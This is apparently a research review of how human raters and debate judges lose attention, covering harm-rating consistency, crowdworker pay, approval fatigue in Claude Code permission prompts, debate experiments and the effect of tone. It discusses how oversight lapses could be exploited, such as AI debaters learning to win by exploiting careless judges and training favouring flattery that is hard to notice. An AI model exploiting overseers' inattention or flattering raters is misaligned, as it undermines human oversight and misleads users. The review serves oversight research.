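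Ghafouri and colleagues also report a larger figure, 240 inconsistencies among 673 pairs of ratings, or 36%. But most of these ratings are for pairs in which one prompt really is worse. Going by the definitions in their appendix, in roughly 100 of the 240 the rater seems to have given the worse prompt a clearly higher score, as a careful rater should.

The researchers measured each rater's consistency to find out whether inconsistent raters change the final labels. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept only the theme labels on which all three agreed. For each theme with at least five prompts, they divided the variation in a rater's scores by the variation in that rater's scores on random sets of prompts. A ratio near 1 means the scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. A low ratio means they cluster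 by theme, which the researchers treat as consistency.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the line between harmless and harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 of the 150 prompts, or about 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11 labels. The paper's headline claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the label for 18.6% of prompts, but this figure appears to add the two results together.

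Labels changed because the stricter raters pushed borderline prompts over the line. PluriHarms contains many of these, since Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of its prompts to fall in the middle of the harm scale. A dataset of mostly clear cases would probably show fewer changes.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that when raters are inconsistent, they tend to be permissive. Random clicking could produce the same pattern. Someone who clicks at random on the scale averages about 50, so they look lenient if attentive raters average 65. They would look strict on a set of mostly harmless prompts, where attentive raters would average below 50.

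The ratio can also make a careless rater look consistent. One rater might give 90 to anything that mentions children and 10 to anything about money, without reading further. These scores do not vary within a theme, so the ratio is zero. Another rater might read closely and give scores from 5 to 95 within both themes, depending on what each prompt asks for. That rater's ratio is near 1, so the filter might remove the careful rater and keep the satisficer.

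Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection that raters were simply inattentive by pointing out that even people who pass attention checks contradict themselves, and that contradictions depend on the wording and the kind of content. Neither point rules out carelessness. Passing a check shows only that the person was reading at that moment, and a bored rater may skim greetings more than questions about reactors. The researchers also classified the repeated ratings largely by content. If they could think of no reason to have a preference about a greeting, they usually inferred a non-attitude, but a careless click would have looked the same.

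The paper shows that some ratings are unstable, but not why. A better test would have raters score the same items again, and offer a randomly chosen group of raters more time and a bonus for careful reading. If the contradictions mostly disappeared in that group, carelessness would be the more likely cause. If they remained, the raters probably had no settled view, so making them work harder would not reveal one.

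### Pay, rejection and resentment

Paying raters by the comparison rewards withdrawal. At 50 cents a comparison, a rater who spends six minutes on each pair of answers earns $5 an hour, and one who spends a minute earns $30. Careful work pays better only if the employer catches most of the skimming. Eckman and colleagues write that many crowdworkers earn less than the minimum wage and have no job security, and that some see violent or abusive material without mental health support.

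Employers on Mechanical Turk could also reject finished work and keep the payment. In 2016 McInnis and colleagues analysed 437 comments from workers and found that unfair rejection was one of the main risks workers faced. Some rejections came from unclear instructions or technical faults, and workers had little chance to appeal. They protected themselves by avoiding unfamiliar employers and choosing safer tasks. Workers have less reason to try if rejection seems unrelated to effort. A worker who thinks employers reject unusual answers may instead guess what most people would say, which makes raters agree more without making them more accurate.

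Resentment of an employer could plausibly have the same effects, but direct evidence that it makes AI raters careless is hard to find. It could also lead to sabotage, which would look different in the data. When one of two answers is known to be better, a rater who clicks at random is right about half the time, while one who deliberately picks the worse answer is right much less often.

### Routine approval of permission requests

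People also withdraw when they supervise AI agents in their own work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported an acceptance rate of 97%.

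Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate alone does not show that users have withdrawn. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, though a plan gives them more to disagree with. Their settings are clearer evidence of withdrawal. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking.

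Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. An outside firm had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and partway through each session it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but only about 5% did when it came after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

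Fatigue could explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but about five in six testers approved the command even early on, so most of the failure came from something already present near the start, whether low effort or not recognising the danger. The testers who had seen 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic does not report how often testers refused safe commands, so readers cannot tell whether they had become worse at spotting danger or just more willing to approve everything.

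The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. But they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing manual approval with its own classifier, so it had an interest in a low human score.

It also examined real sessions its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those where the classifier made the decisions. However, users could choose between the modes and may have chosen differently for riskier work.

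## When have judges stopped paying attention in human debate experiments?

Two research teams ran debates with human judges, then reviewed the wrong verdicts to find the causes. In both studies, some judges had missed an argument presented to them. In one study, some had also ended the debate before anyone could answer their reasoning. Because this evidence comes from debates, it doesn't have to be extrapolated from radar monitoring or parole hearings. But the researchers found few lapses, and they identified them by rereading debates they already knew the judge had got wrong.

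### Ending the debate too soon

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports experiments from 2023 in which 19 people took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and six belonged to the research team. Each question was about a science-fiction story of roughly 5,000 words that only the debaters could read. They could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. After each round, the judge wrote comments or questions, said how likely each answer was, and chose whether to continue.

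Human debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for human consultancies, and judges were more accurate in debates (84% against 74%). Shorter debates save judges effort, which is good if they stop because the question is settled. But Michael and colleagues found that in a third of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped prematurely. In 25% the judge decided after a single round, and in another 8% the judge switched answers and immediately ended the debate. In both cases, the debaters could not challenge the judge's final reasoning. The percentages imply about 24 wrong verdicts in 154 debates, of which about eight followed a premature stop.

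Eight debates cannot show that early stopping causes mistakes, because judges also stop early when the answer is obvious, and those verdicts are mostly right. A fair test would compare error rates in short and long debates. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds with a standard deviation of 1.1, so perhaps one in seven, or about 22, ended after a single round. Six of those would be wrong (27%), compared with 18 of the other 132 (14%). The error rate would be higher in the short debates, as expected, but with numbers this small the difference could be due to chance.

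Two transcripts show how another round can affect a judge, though the researchers picked them as illustrations. One debate asked why a Russian spy in a story called "The Cool War" sold small arms to some Cubans. After the first round, the judge was 70% sure of the wrong answer and complained that the debater arguing for the right one had not mentioned arms. But the debater had quoted a line about "a cache of small arms", and replied, "Judge are u serious?" The judge apologised, writing "not sure where I was mentally last week", and asked for more evidence. After the third round, the judge was 99% sure of the right answer.

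In the second debate, about a story called "The Avenger", another judge was also 70% sure of the wrong answer after one round. This judge stopped there because "there is likely to be no follow up".

The apology in the first debate suggests that about a week had passed between the judge's turns. Participants could log in whenever they liked, although the researchers also set aside weekly times for them to debate together. A judge who comes back to a half-remembered transcript can miss things without being tired or lazy.

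Forcing judges to continue would not always make them more accurate either. In a consultancy on the same question about "The Cool War", the judge questioned a dishonest consultant for eleven rounds, repeatedly asking for longer quotations, and was still 60% sure of the wrong answer at the end.

### What one more round was worth

The researchers ranked judges in these experiments by their average score. The score for a debate was log2(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Certainty in the right answer scores 0, an even split scores −1, and giving the right answer only 25% scores −2. Because confident mistakes lose so many points, judges do best on average by reporting what they believe.

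Suppose a judge is 90% sure of one answer and is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If the judge stops now, the expected score is 0.9 × log2(0.9) + 0.1 × log2(0.1), or about −0.47. If another round would leave the judge 95% sure of one answer or the other, the expected score would rise to about −0.29. That gain of 0.18 is larger than the 0.05 penalty for another round, so the judge should continue.

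Much less informative rounds can also be worth the penalty. Michael and colleagues chose the penalty partly because a judge at 90% would benefit from a round that raised their confidence to only 92%. The judge of "The Avenger" was at 70% and would have benefited from a round that raised their confidence to 74%. Under the scoring rule, stopping at 70% made sense only if the judge expected to learn almost nothing from another round, which is the reason the judge gave.

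Real rounds were less useful than the one in the worked example. In human debates, the average round improved the judge's score by 0.09 before the penalty, still more than the 0.05 deducted for it. In consultancies with human or AI experts, the average round added only 0.01, and in debates between AI systems it added almost nothing. Judges in those three conditions averaged between −1.16 and −1.24, worse than the −1 they would have scored by declaring an even split at the start and stopping.

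The scoring rule gave judges reason to persist in human debates but to give up elsewhere. The score therefore conflicted with the purpose of oversight. Judges who gave up at the start would have been right only half the time, whereas those who persisted were right in 74% to 80% of cases. They still scored poorly because they were sometimes confidently wrong and lost points for every extra round.

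The researchers held regular feedback sessions with participants, mainly about consultancies and AI debaters. They suggested that a judge who was learning little from an AI should consider stopping with low confidence. This is deliberate withdrawal, but it is less harmful because the judge admits to being unsure. The researchers also told judges and human consultants to "hide your frustration", so some people were presumably frustrated, but they did not measure whether frustration changed any verdicts.

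### Fatigue, overconfidence or weak incentives?

Michael and colleagues suggest that judges stopped early because another round took time and effort, which the researchers had not accounted for when they set the penalty. They also think stronger incentives for correct verdicts would help. Stopping for this reason is a form of withdrawal, and it could happen in the first debate of the day, before a judge is tired.

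Pay probably gave judges little reason either to rush or to persist. The researchers paid them by the hour, so an extra round did not lower their hourly earnings, though it would for a rater paid by the item. But a better verdict earned them only a higher place on a leaderboard, not more money. A gain of 0.13 points, after the penalty, may not be worth waiting again for two debaters to write their replies.

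Overconfidence could have the same effect even in a judge who cares about the score. When judges in human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time. A judge who feels 99% sure expects to gain at most 0.08 from another round, or 0.03 after the penalty. If such judges are right 88% of the time, their average score is about −0.81, so they could gain far more than they expect.

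Overconfidence is a poor explanation for a judge stopping at 70% confidence. Below 90% confidence, judges in human debates tended to be underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their stated confidence implied. The judge in the debate about "The Avenger" gave the losing answer a 30% chance and so was not highly confident, although the researchers present the debate as a case of a highly confident, miscalibrated verdict. The judge's mistake was to assume the debaters had nothing more to say.

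The evidence for fatigue is weaker. Participants averaged about 22 verdicts each across the 413 debates and consultancies, over a period of up to seven months. They also read the stories and wrote arguments, and some may have judged several debates in one evening, so they could have been tired at times. But the paper does not report how long they had been working when they stopped a debate early.

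The three explanations predict different patterns. If judges stop early because they are tired, they should do so more often as a working session goes on. If they are overconfident, they should stop early most often when they report probabilities near 100%, and less often once they learn how often such verdicts are wrong. If incentives are too weak, a cash bonus tied to the score should make judges continue longer from the first debate. Researchers could check the overconfidence prediction without a new experiment, because the released dataset includes transcripts with the judge's probabilities at every turn.

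### Missed evidence

Judges given a fixed number of rounds can't stop early, but they can still read carelessly. Khan and colleagues gave their judges three rounds, partly because judges had stopped early in the 2023 experiments. Their study used the same collection of stories as those experiments, with AI systems as the debaters and consultants. In some sessions the judge could ask questions between rounds, and in others the judge only read a finished transcript. Transcripts could run to 900 words, which takes just under four minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

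The 21 judges had good reasons to pay attention. The researchers had recruited 30 people and dropped those who disagreed most with the others or wrote poor explanations. They paid the judges $35 an hour and required a written explanation for every verdict. Even so, 161 of the 953 verdicts in the main test were wrong. The error rate was 12% after debates and 22% after consultancies.

Inattention contributed to 25% of the wrong debate verdicts and 11% of the wrong consultancy verdicts. In the 2023 experiments, the figures were 38% and 20%. Judges made fewer mistakes after debates, so as a share of all verdicts, mistakes involving inattention were almost equally common in debate and consultancy. The higher percentages for debate therefore don't show that judges paid less attention to debates.

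| Study and protocol | Wrong verdicts | Wrong verdicts involving inattention | All verdicts that were wrong and involved inattention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debate | 16% | 38% | 6% |
| Michael and colleagues, human consultancy | 26% | 20% | 5% |
| Khan and colleagues, debate | 12% | 25% | 3% |
| Khan and colleagues, consultancy | 22% | 11% | 2% |

Inattention makes up a smaller share of the mistakes in consultancy because judges so often fail to get key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. This happened in 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts that Khan and colleagues examined.

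The last column probably understates how often judges lapsed, because someone who misses an argument can still pick the right answer by luck, and neither team checked correct verdicts for lapses. If inattentive judges were right half the time, the true rates would be about double those in the table. Ordinary raters might lapse even more often, since one study used mainly competitive debaters and their researchers, and the other removed its weakest judges before the test.

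Researchers also can't easily tell whether a judge was inattentive or the debate was confusing. Khan and colleagues attributed 9% of the wrong debate verdicts (about five debates) and 1% of the wrong consultancy verdicts (about one consultancy) partly to transcripts that even an attentive judge would struggle to follow. But someone who has read the story and knows the answer will find a transcript easier to follow than the judge did, so the researchers may have blamed some judges for missing evidence that was never clear.

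In 4% of the wrong debate verdicts and 3% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge's explanation supported one answer but the judge accidentally selected the other. These judges had understood the case well enough to explain it, so asking them to confirm their choice might have caught the mistake.

The later study had lower rates of inattention, but the comparison doesn't show which of its precautions, if any, kept judges attentive. These were fixed rounds, written explanations and the removal of weak judges. The two studies defined inattention slightly differently, and the debaters were people in one and AI systems in the other. The debate figures also rest on only about nine inattentive verdicts in the earlier study and 14 in the later one.

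### Differences between judges

If a few careless judges caused most of the lapses, a developer could find them and retrain or replace them. In the 2023 human debates, the two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and the top half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time, so the other half made most of the mistakes. The paper does not report whether the same people also accounted for the early stopping.

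Khan and colleagues found that judges' accuracy varied less after debates than after consultancies, mainly because some judges were much better than others at resisting a consultant who argued for the wrong answer. Debate may therefore depend less than consultancy on finding unusually good judges.

Some of that difference would appear by chance even if every judge were equally good. Each judge saw about 23 debates. If all of them had the same 88% chance of being right in each debate, their scores would have a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. If the chance were 78%, roughly the accuracy after consultancies, the standard deviation would be about nine points. A judge who got 80% of debates right could therefore have been as attentive as one who got 95% right.

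The judges' own comments show little sign of overload. Khan and colleagues sent them a questionnaire partway through the study, before the main test, and 16 of the 21 replied. Twelve found debates easier to judge than consultancies. Nine said longer arguments were easier to judge, and six said length made no difference. Seven wanted more than three rounds, and none said they usually made up their minds after the first. Participants in the 2023 experiments also said human consultancies felt considerably harder than human debates.

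These answers suggest that judges often wanted more information than they got. But the answers describe how hard the work seemed, not how well the judges did it, and the five who did not reply may have been the least engaged. A judge who likes long arguments may also simply trust them more.

### Arguments that judges may have ignored

Judges may also stop paying attention to a debate because they have another source of information. In two 2022 studies, Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates on questions from the same collection of stories, and judges could look at the story itself for only 90 seconds. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

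Michael and colleagues suggest that the result may have arisen because judges could learn more by skimming the story than from the debaters' arguments and quotations. If so, the judges may have paid the debaters little attention. Someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through 360 words in 90 seconds, or about 7% of a 5,000-word story. The debaters in the 2023 experiments revealed 3.5% of the story on average. This comparison makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove that skimming is better, because debaters choose passages that matter to the question.

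Judges with limited time may be right to ignore weak arguments and rely on the original text. But if they did, the experiments tested debate on people who were barely using it. Researchers could check this by replacing the arguments with ones about another story. If accuracy stayed the same, the judges had not been relying on what the debaters wrote.

The debates also allowed at most one refutation, and judges could not ask questions, so a debater could make a doubtful claim without having to defend it for long. In the 2023 experiments, the debate could always continue, and the judge could demand evidence. Too much changed between the two sets of experiments to attribute the difference in results to attention alone.

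### Accuracy from one debate to the next

None of these findings shows whether judges get worse as they judge more debates. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues had people judge dozens of debates or consultancies, but neither paper breaks down accuracy by the order in which a judge saw them or reports how long judges worked without a break. These experiments therefore provide no published figure to compare with the falling agreement among the students who labelled tweets in Setswana.

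The closest thing to a long-term record is the batches of questions that Khan and colleagues gave their judges from November 2023 to January 2024. When judges read finished debates between GPT-4 models, their accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% in every batch, which is some evidence against a large decline over those weeks. But the questions, models and argument lengths changed between batches, so better debaters could have hidden a decline in the judges.

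The main test would allow a better analysis because each judge answered the same 47 questions in a different random order, so early and late verdicts should be about equally difficult. Researchers could compare each judge's accuracy in the first half of their verdicts with the second. With 953 verdicts, they would have a good chance of detecting a fall of about seven percentage points, but could easily miss a smaller one. They would also need to know when each verdict was given, because a judge's fortieth debate might be the first of a new day.

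Timing could affect the main result of the 2023 experiments, because the team began collecting human debates in February and introduced consultancies only in June. If judges became less attentive over those months, their accuracy would have fallen more in consultancies, making debate look better than it is. Practice at judging would have the opposite effect. Michael and colleagues checked that the difference remained after they controlled for who was judging, but this does not control for when they judged. The later study avoids the problem because it mixed debates and consultancies within each batch, and it also found debate more accurate.

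The large studies from 2026 cannot measure a decline in attention from one debate to the next, because each participant judged only one. Carro and colleagues chose this design for their 507 judges so that one debate could not influence the next. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used the same design in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, with sessions they expected to last 15 minutes. They also excluded 31 of 400 participants for failing a check on the story or reading too fast, which removed some of the people most likely to have withdrawn.

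Even the judges who saw many debates had a light workload. Khan and colleagues report 6,476 verdicts from more than a thousand hours of judging, or a little over nine minutes per verdict. In the main test, judges had four weeks to answer their 47 questions, which would take about one full working day at that rate.

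## How does the tone of an argument change the verdict?

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell ask whether people are better at judging calm debates than emotional ones. They ask because developers could restrict AI debaters to whichever style people judge better.

No published experiment seems to have varied hostility in an AI debate with a known right answer. Liu and colleagues came closest. They had AI systems argue over who was guilty in a detective story, then rewrote one side's speeches in four styles meant to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon or length. None of the styles was rude. The rewritten side gained 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. Carro and colleagues varied the judges and the protocol, but not the tone.

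The evidence on hostile tone comes mostly from political arguments, health advice and disputes between scientists. Researchers usually measure whether people change their minds, not whether they end up right. Suppose judges pick the honest debater 75% of the time when both sides are calm, and rudeness lowers a debater's chance of winning by ten percentage points. If only the honest debater is rude, accuracy falls to 65%. If only the dishonest one is rude, it rises to 85%. If each is rude in half the debates, the effects cancel out and average accuracy stays at 75%.

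Training should soon make both debaters polite if rudeness loses debates, and hostile if it wins them. If both are hostile, judges will have to weigh the evidence while the debaters insult each other. Irving and Askell asked a question similar to whether judges can do this. To test it, an experimenter would have to make both debaters hostile. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 60% to 50% would take about 390 judges for the hostile version and another 390 for the calm one.

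### Rude speakers lose credibility

Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, asked about 3,300 people in the US and UK to state their position on a political issue that mattered to them. GPT-4 then wrote a counterargument. The researchers randomly varied whether it was respectful, whether it used evidence or emotion, whether it offered compromise, and which party its writer supported. People thought disrespectful writers made weaker arguments and knew less about politics, whether they used evidence or emotion.

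Disrespect also made participants less open to other views on the issue. It did not change their own position or how certain they were of it, but this is weak evidence that tone has no effect on verdicts. Evidence did not change their positions any more than emotional appeals did, perhaps because participants had chosen issues they already felt strongly about. Both tone and evidence should more easily sway a debate judge who has no stake in the question.

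Tone made little difference even where more people changed their minds. Vargiu, Nai and Valli (2024), in *Uncivil yet persuasive?*, showed 1,340 people in Switzerland and about 1,800 in the US a message on a controversial subject, such as parental consent for teenagers' gender transitions. The civil and uncivil Swiss versions differed only in their two introductory sentences, which either expressed understanding for the opposing view or called it "complete bullshit". About 41% of the Swiss participants moved towards the message and 26% moved away, but the two versions were about equally persuasive. In the US, the versions' persuasive effects differed by 0.04 standard deviations, and the sample was large enough that a true difference of more than about 0.13 is unlikely.

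The Swiss result may not hold for people who skim, because the researchers excluded the 48% of participants who failed an attention check, and a judge who has stopped following an argument can still notice swearing.

In *Keep Calm in Heated Debates*, Tkotz, Kienhues and colleagues gave 222 trainee teachers a newspaper article in which two scientific experts disagreed, either neutrally or with personal attacks. Readers of the uncivil version thought the experts had less expertise, integrity and goodwill. But both groups rated the scientific findings about equally useful for the classroom.

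In all these experiments, rudeness damaged people's opinion of the speaker or the exchange more clearly than it changed their view of the subject. This is only mildly reassuring for debate, where a speaker's credibility may count for more. Participants were deciding what they thought about an issue, whereas a debate judge has to choose between two speakers and often cannot check what they say.

### Rudeness as a sign of expertise

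Rudeness may help a speaker who already seems to know the subject. In *The Dr. House Effect*, Garcia‐Marques, Silva and colleagues (2026) gave students a polite or impolite message about skincare from either a dermatologist or a teenager's mother. In three experiments with 96, 91 and 78 participants, the impolite dermatologist was more persuasive than the polite one by 0.41 to 0.52 standard deviations. Politeness tended to help the mother. AI debaters are more like the dermatologist, since they usually know more than the judge.

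But these experiments are weak evidence. The first two assigned whole school classes to one version or another, so existing differences between classes could explain the results. In the third, the difference between the two dermatologists is statistically significant only with a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08. The polite and impolite messages also differed in content. The polite one said that beautiful skin makes people feel good, while the impolite one said that being ugly was no excuse for neglecting one's skin.

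The researchers did not test whether the rude dermatologist seemed more confident, so confidence is only one possible explanation. There is better evidence that a debater can benefit from sounding confident without being rude. For the 2023 paper *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers in more and less assertive styles. Raters trusted the assertive answers more and were less likely to spot factual errors in them.

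Certainty does not always persuade people, though. *Winning Arguments* (Tan et al., 2016) studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Among replies to the same post, the successful ones contained more hedges, such as "it could be the case". The hedges may not have caused the success, and the posters had asked for counterarguments. The forum also bans rude and hostile comments, so its data are a poor guide to how well open hostility works.

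### Resistance and disengagement

Reactance is the urge to resist a message that seems to restrict one's freedom to choose. Dillard and Shen (2005), who studied messages about flossing and alcohol, described it as a mixture of anger and critical thoughts about the message. Controlling language such as "you must" can provoke it even without an insult. Findings on reactance have been inconsistent, so Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. According to PsyPost's *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reactance makes such messages less persuasive, but not by much.

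A debater who writes "any competent judge must reject this" might provoke the same resistance. The effect could well be smaller than in health research, because people reading a message about alcohol are being told how to live, while the judge has nothing to lose in deciding a question about a detective story.

Hostility may also make readers fall back on what they already believe. In *The “Nasty Effect”* (2014), Anderson, Brossard and colleagues showed a representative sample of Americans a balanced news story about nanotechnology, followed by readers' comments. The civil and uncivil comments differed only in tone, according to Scientific American's *Academic tone-trolling*. The uncivil comments made supporters and opponents of the technology disagree more about how risky it was. Brossard said in an interview in WFDD's *Nasty Effect* that the uncivil comments were "quite tame" and that more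 than 1,000 people took part.

A smaller replication in Zurich, *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* (2020), tested 162 people and found the effect for nuclear power but not for nanotechnology, the original study's topic. It had only about 80 people for each technology, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

If hostile debates make judges stick to their first answers, their errors would be systematic wherever most people start with the same false belief. In the main debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, only 41% of the human judges' verdicts would have been right if the judges had kept their first answers.

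There is less evidence that a hostile exchange makes people give up. In the experiment by Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues, people who read a disrespectful counterargument were no more likely to quit the survey. About half of all participants clicked a link to learn more about the issue, and tone did not significantly affect this either. Evidence improved people's replies about as much when the counterargument was disrespectful as when it was polite.

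Respectful counterarguments raised the share of high-quality replies by nine percentage points. But a reply had to be respectful to count as high quality, so part of that difference comes from people answering insults with insults. Those people may have put just as much thought into their replies.

In three experiments with 320 students, Buder et al. (2023), in *Online interaction turns the congeniality bias into an uncongeniality bias*, found that people were more likely to answer a comment the more they disagreed with it. This tendency was stronger when the rest of the discussion was friendly to their views. Vargiu and colleagues cite research in which uncivil messages made people less willing to join a political discussion if they disliked disagreement, but not if they tolerated it.

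Participants in most of these studies read only one short exchange. Someone who judges forty hostile debates in a week may well react differently by the end, and none of these experiments tested that.

### The pull towards agreeable answers

Raters who mark down rude answers may end up rewarding agreeable ones. Suppose someone asks an AI to check a business plan that counts the same deposit twice. The AI could say bluntly that the business will run out of money in May, or it could praise the plan and suggest monitoring cash flow. A rater who dislikes bluntness prefers the second answer, although only the first explains the problem.

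Telling people they are wrong is usually less pleasant than agreeing with them, so many answers that seem rude will also contradict the user. If, for example, 80% of the answers raters mark down for rudeness contradict the user, compared with 20% of the rest, a reward model trained on those ratings could learn to score any contradiction lower, even a polite one. The AI would then learn to agree more often, although no rater meant to reward agreement.

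An automatic politeness filter could have the same effect. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) tested how well a language model labelled politeness in 135 pieces of feedback on performances such as recitals. The model recognised all 31 blunt remarks but only one of 14 indirect criticisms. The 14 included "It was interesting", from someone who had privately rated the performance 0 out of 3. Unlike the model, the people who labelled the feedback knew the private ratings. A developer who used such a model to penalise rudeness would teach debaters to avoid plain criticism, which honest debaters need, while veiled insults went unpunished.

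Raters may disagree about what is rude. Vargiu and Garzia argue in *Incivility Does Not Exist* that incivility is a subjective perception that depends on context. If so, a penalty for rudeness would partly reflect who the raters are, and debaters would learn to be polite by the standards of whichever group did most of the rating.

Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred well-written sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear, to correct ones.

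*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants rated sycophantic answers as better and trusted the AI more, although those answers made them less willing to repair the conflict. The ratings show that people like to be told they are right, but not how often this leads them to accept a falsehood, since such conflicts rarely have a known right answer.

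Warmth can also reduce accuracy even when no rater has knowingly preferred a false answer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to write more warmly (*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, 2025). The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks such as answering factual and medical questions. The warmer models were also more likely to confirm users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. If raters reward warmth for its own sake, training could produce some of these errors as a side effect.

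People reward friendliness only up to a point. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) cites reviews that found people trust polite systems more, particularly in health care and education. But in *Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility*, readers of an online health forum thought a writer who used very positive language was more manipulative and less sincere than one who wrote neutrally. They also found the positive writer's health claims less credible.

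A gentle approach may persuade people no better than a direct one. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, an AI discussed immigration or schools with people who disagreed with it. It either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a technique that draws out the other person's own reasons for changing. Each approach had a little over 300 participants per topic. Among people who started with similar views, the different forms of persuasion generally had similar effects.

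Some forms of flattery may therefore fail because people notice them. Training would then favour flattery that is harder to notice, such as leaving out an unwelcome fact. In a debate, the opponent can point out the omission, which gives debate an advantage over a comparison of two answers. Flattery is also harder for a debater who does not know what the judge thinks. Carro and colleagues recorded their judges' beliefs beforehand but did not show them to the debaters. Over a long training run, debaters could still learn which beliefs are common among judges.

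### When tone is evidence

Judges are sometimes right to consider tone. When a rater compares replies to an upset customer, courtesy is part of what makes a reply good. On a factual question, tone helps a judge only if speakers who are right tend to sound different from those who are wrong.

Suppose a human expert answers 80% of questions correctly, and sounds hesitant on 20% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. When the expert hesitates, the chance that the answer is right falls from 80% to 57%, so the hesitation is useful evidence for a listener. Two AI debaters that have learned to sound certain would give the judge no such clue. UK AISI asks whether AI models give signals comparable to an expert's tone or confidence, and suggests that researchers might find them with tools that examine a model's internal workings.

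Irving and Askell worried that in experiments with human debaters, a liar's tone of voice or a pause to invent an answer might reveal the lie. Honest debaters would then win for a reason that might not apply to AI systems. Irving and Askell suggested showing judges finished transcripts to remove some of these clues.

A hostile remark can also contain useful information. "My opponent has now misquoted the contract three times" is an attack, but the judge can check it against the contract, whereas "My opponent is a liar" is just as hostile and gives the judge nothing to check. Rewriting the first remark in a neutral tone would keep the useful information, but penalizing its hostility would discourage debaters from exposing false quotations.

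### Judges who dislike the debater, the AI or the work

A judge can resent a debater who is polite. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people discussed an issue with a chatbot that agreed with them, opposed them or gave a balanced view. The opposing chatbot averaged a trust score of 4.56, compared with 5.17 for the agreeing one and 5.49 for the balanced one. Three people, 11% of those who talked to the opposing chatbot, described it as pushy or rigid. Another thought it unreliable because it had adopted their opinion after a single challenge.

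Judges may also distrust debaters just for taking one side. In *Conflicting evidence or conflicting opinions?* (Mayweg-Paus and Jucks, 2017), 150 students read a discussion between two experts about children's computer use. Students trusted the experts more when each gave arguments for and against than when each defended one position. Debate requires each AI system to defend one position, so it may lower trust in both. This lower trust need not favour either side, unless one debater learns to look balanced by conceding unimportant points.

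In consultancy, a single AI advises the judge, so a judge who resents being contradicted can only resent that AI. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people's judgements of factual claims about COVID-19. Judges often resisted when a lone AI consultant disagreed with their initial view, and often became more confident when it agreed, whether or not the view was correct. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and helped people with both mainstream and sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. One side in a debate usually defends what the judge already thinks, which might make disagreement from the other side easier to tolerate. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of evidence, because a debate also gives the judge more evidence.

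General distrust of AI seems to have less effect on persuasion than one might expect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites a study in which Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. Some participants read that an AI expert had written the message, others that a human expert had, and others saw no label. Most people believed the labels, but the messages were about equally persuasive in every group. A dislike of AI would not favour either side in a debate between two AI systems, but it could distort preference data that compares an AI's answer with a person's, if raters can tell which is which.

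The material can also distress raters. In 2023 *Time* reported on workers in Kenya who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech for OpenAI through the outsourcing company Sama. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Three said they had to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and all four workers *Time* interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally.

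*Time* did not examine whether distress made the labels less accurate. A distressed rater who wants a passage off the screen may click the first plausible label, while one who has become numb may rate later passages as milder than they are. The second error is systematic and makes harmful material look acceptable. An experimenter could check for this numbing by giving raters the same moderately offensive passages after either an abusive batch or an ordinary one.

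## Can a debater win by exploiting a tired or careless judge?

Training rewards an AI debater for winning, so it can strengthen habits that win only when the judge misses something, even if the debater doesn't plan to exploit the judge's mistakes.

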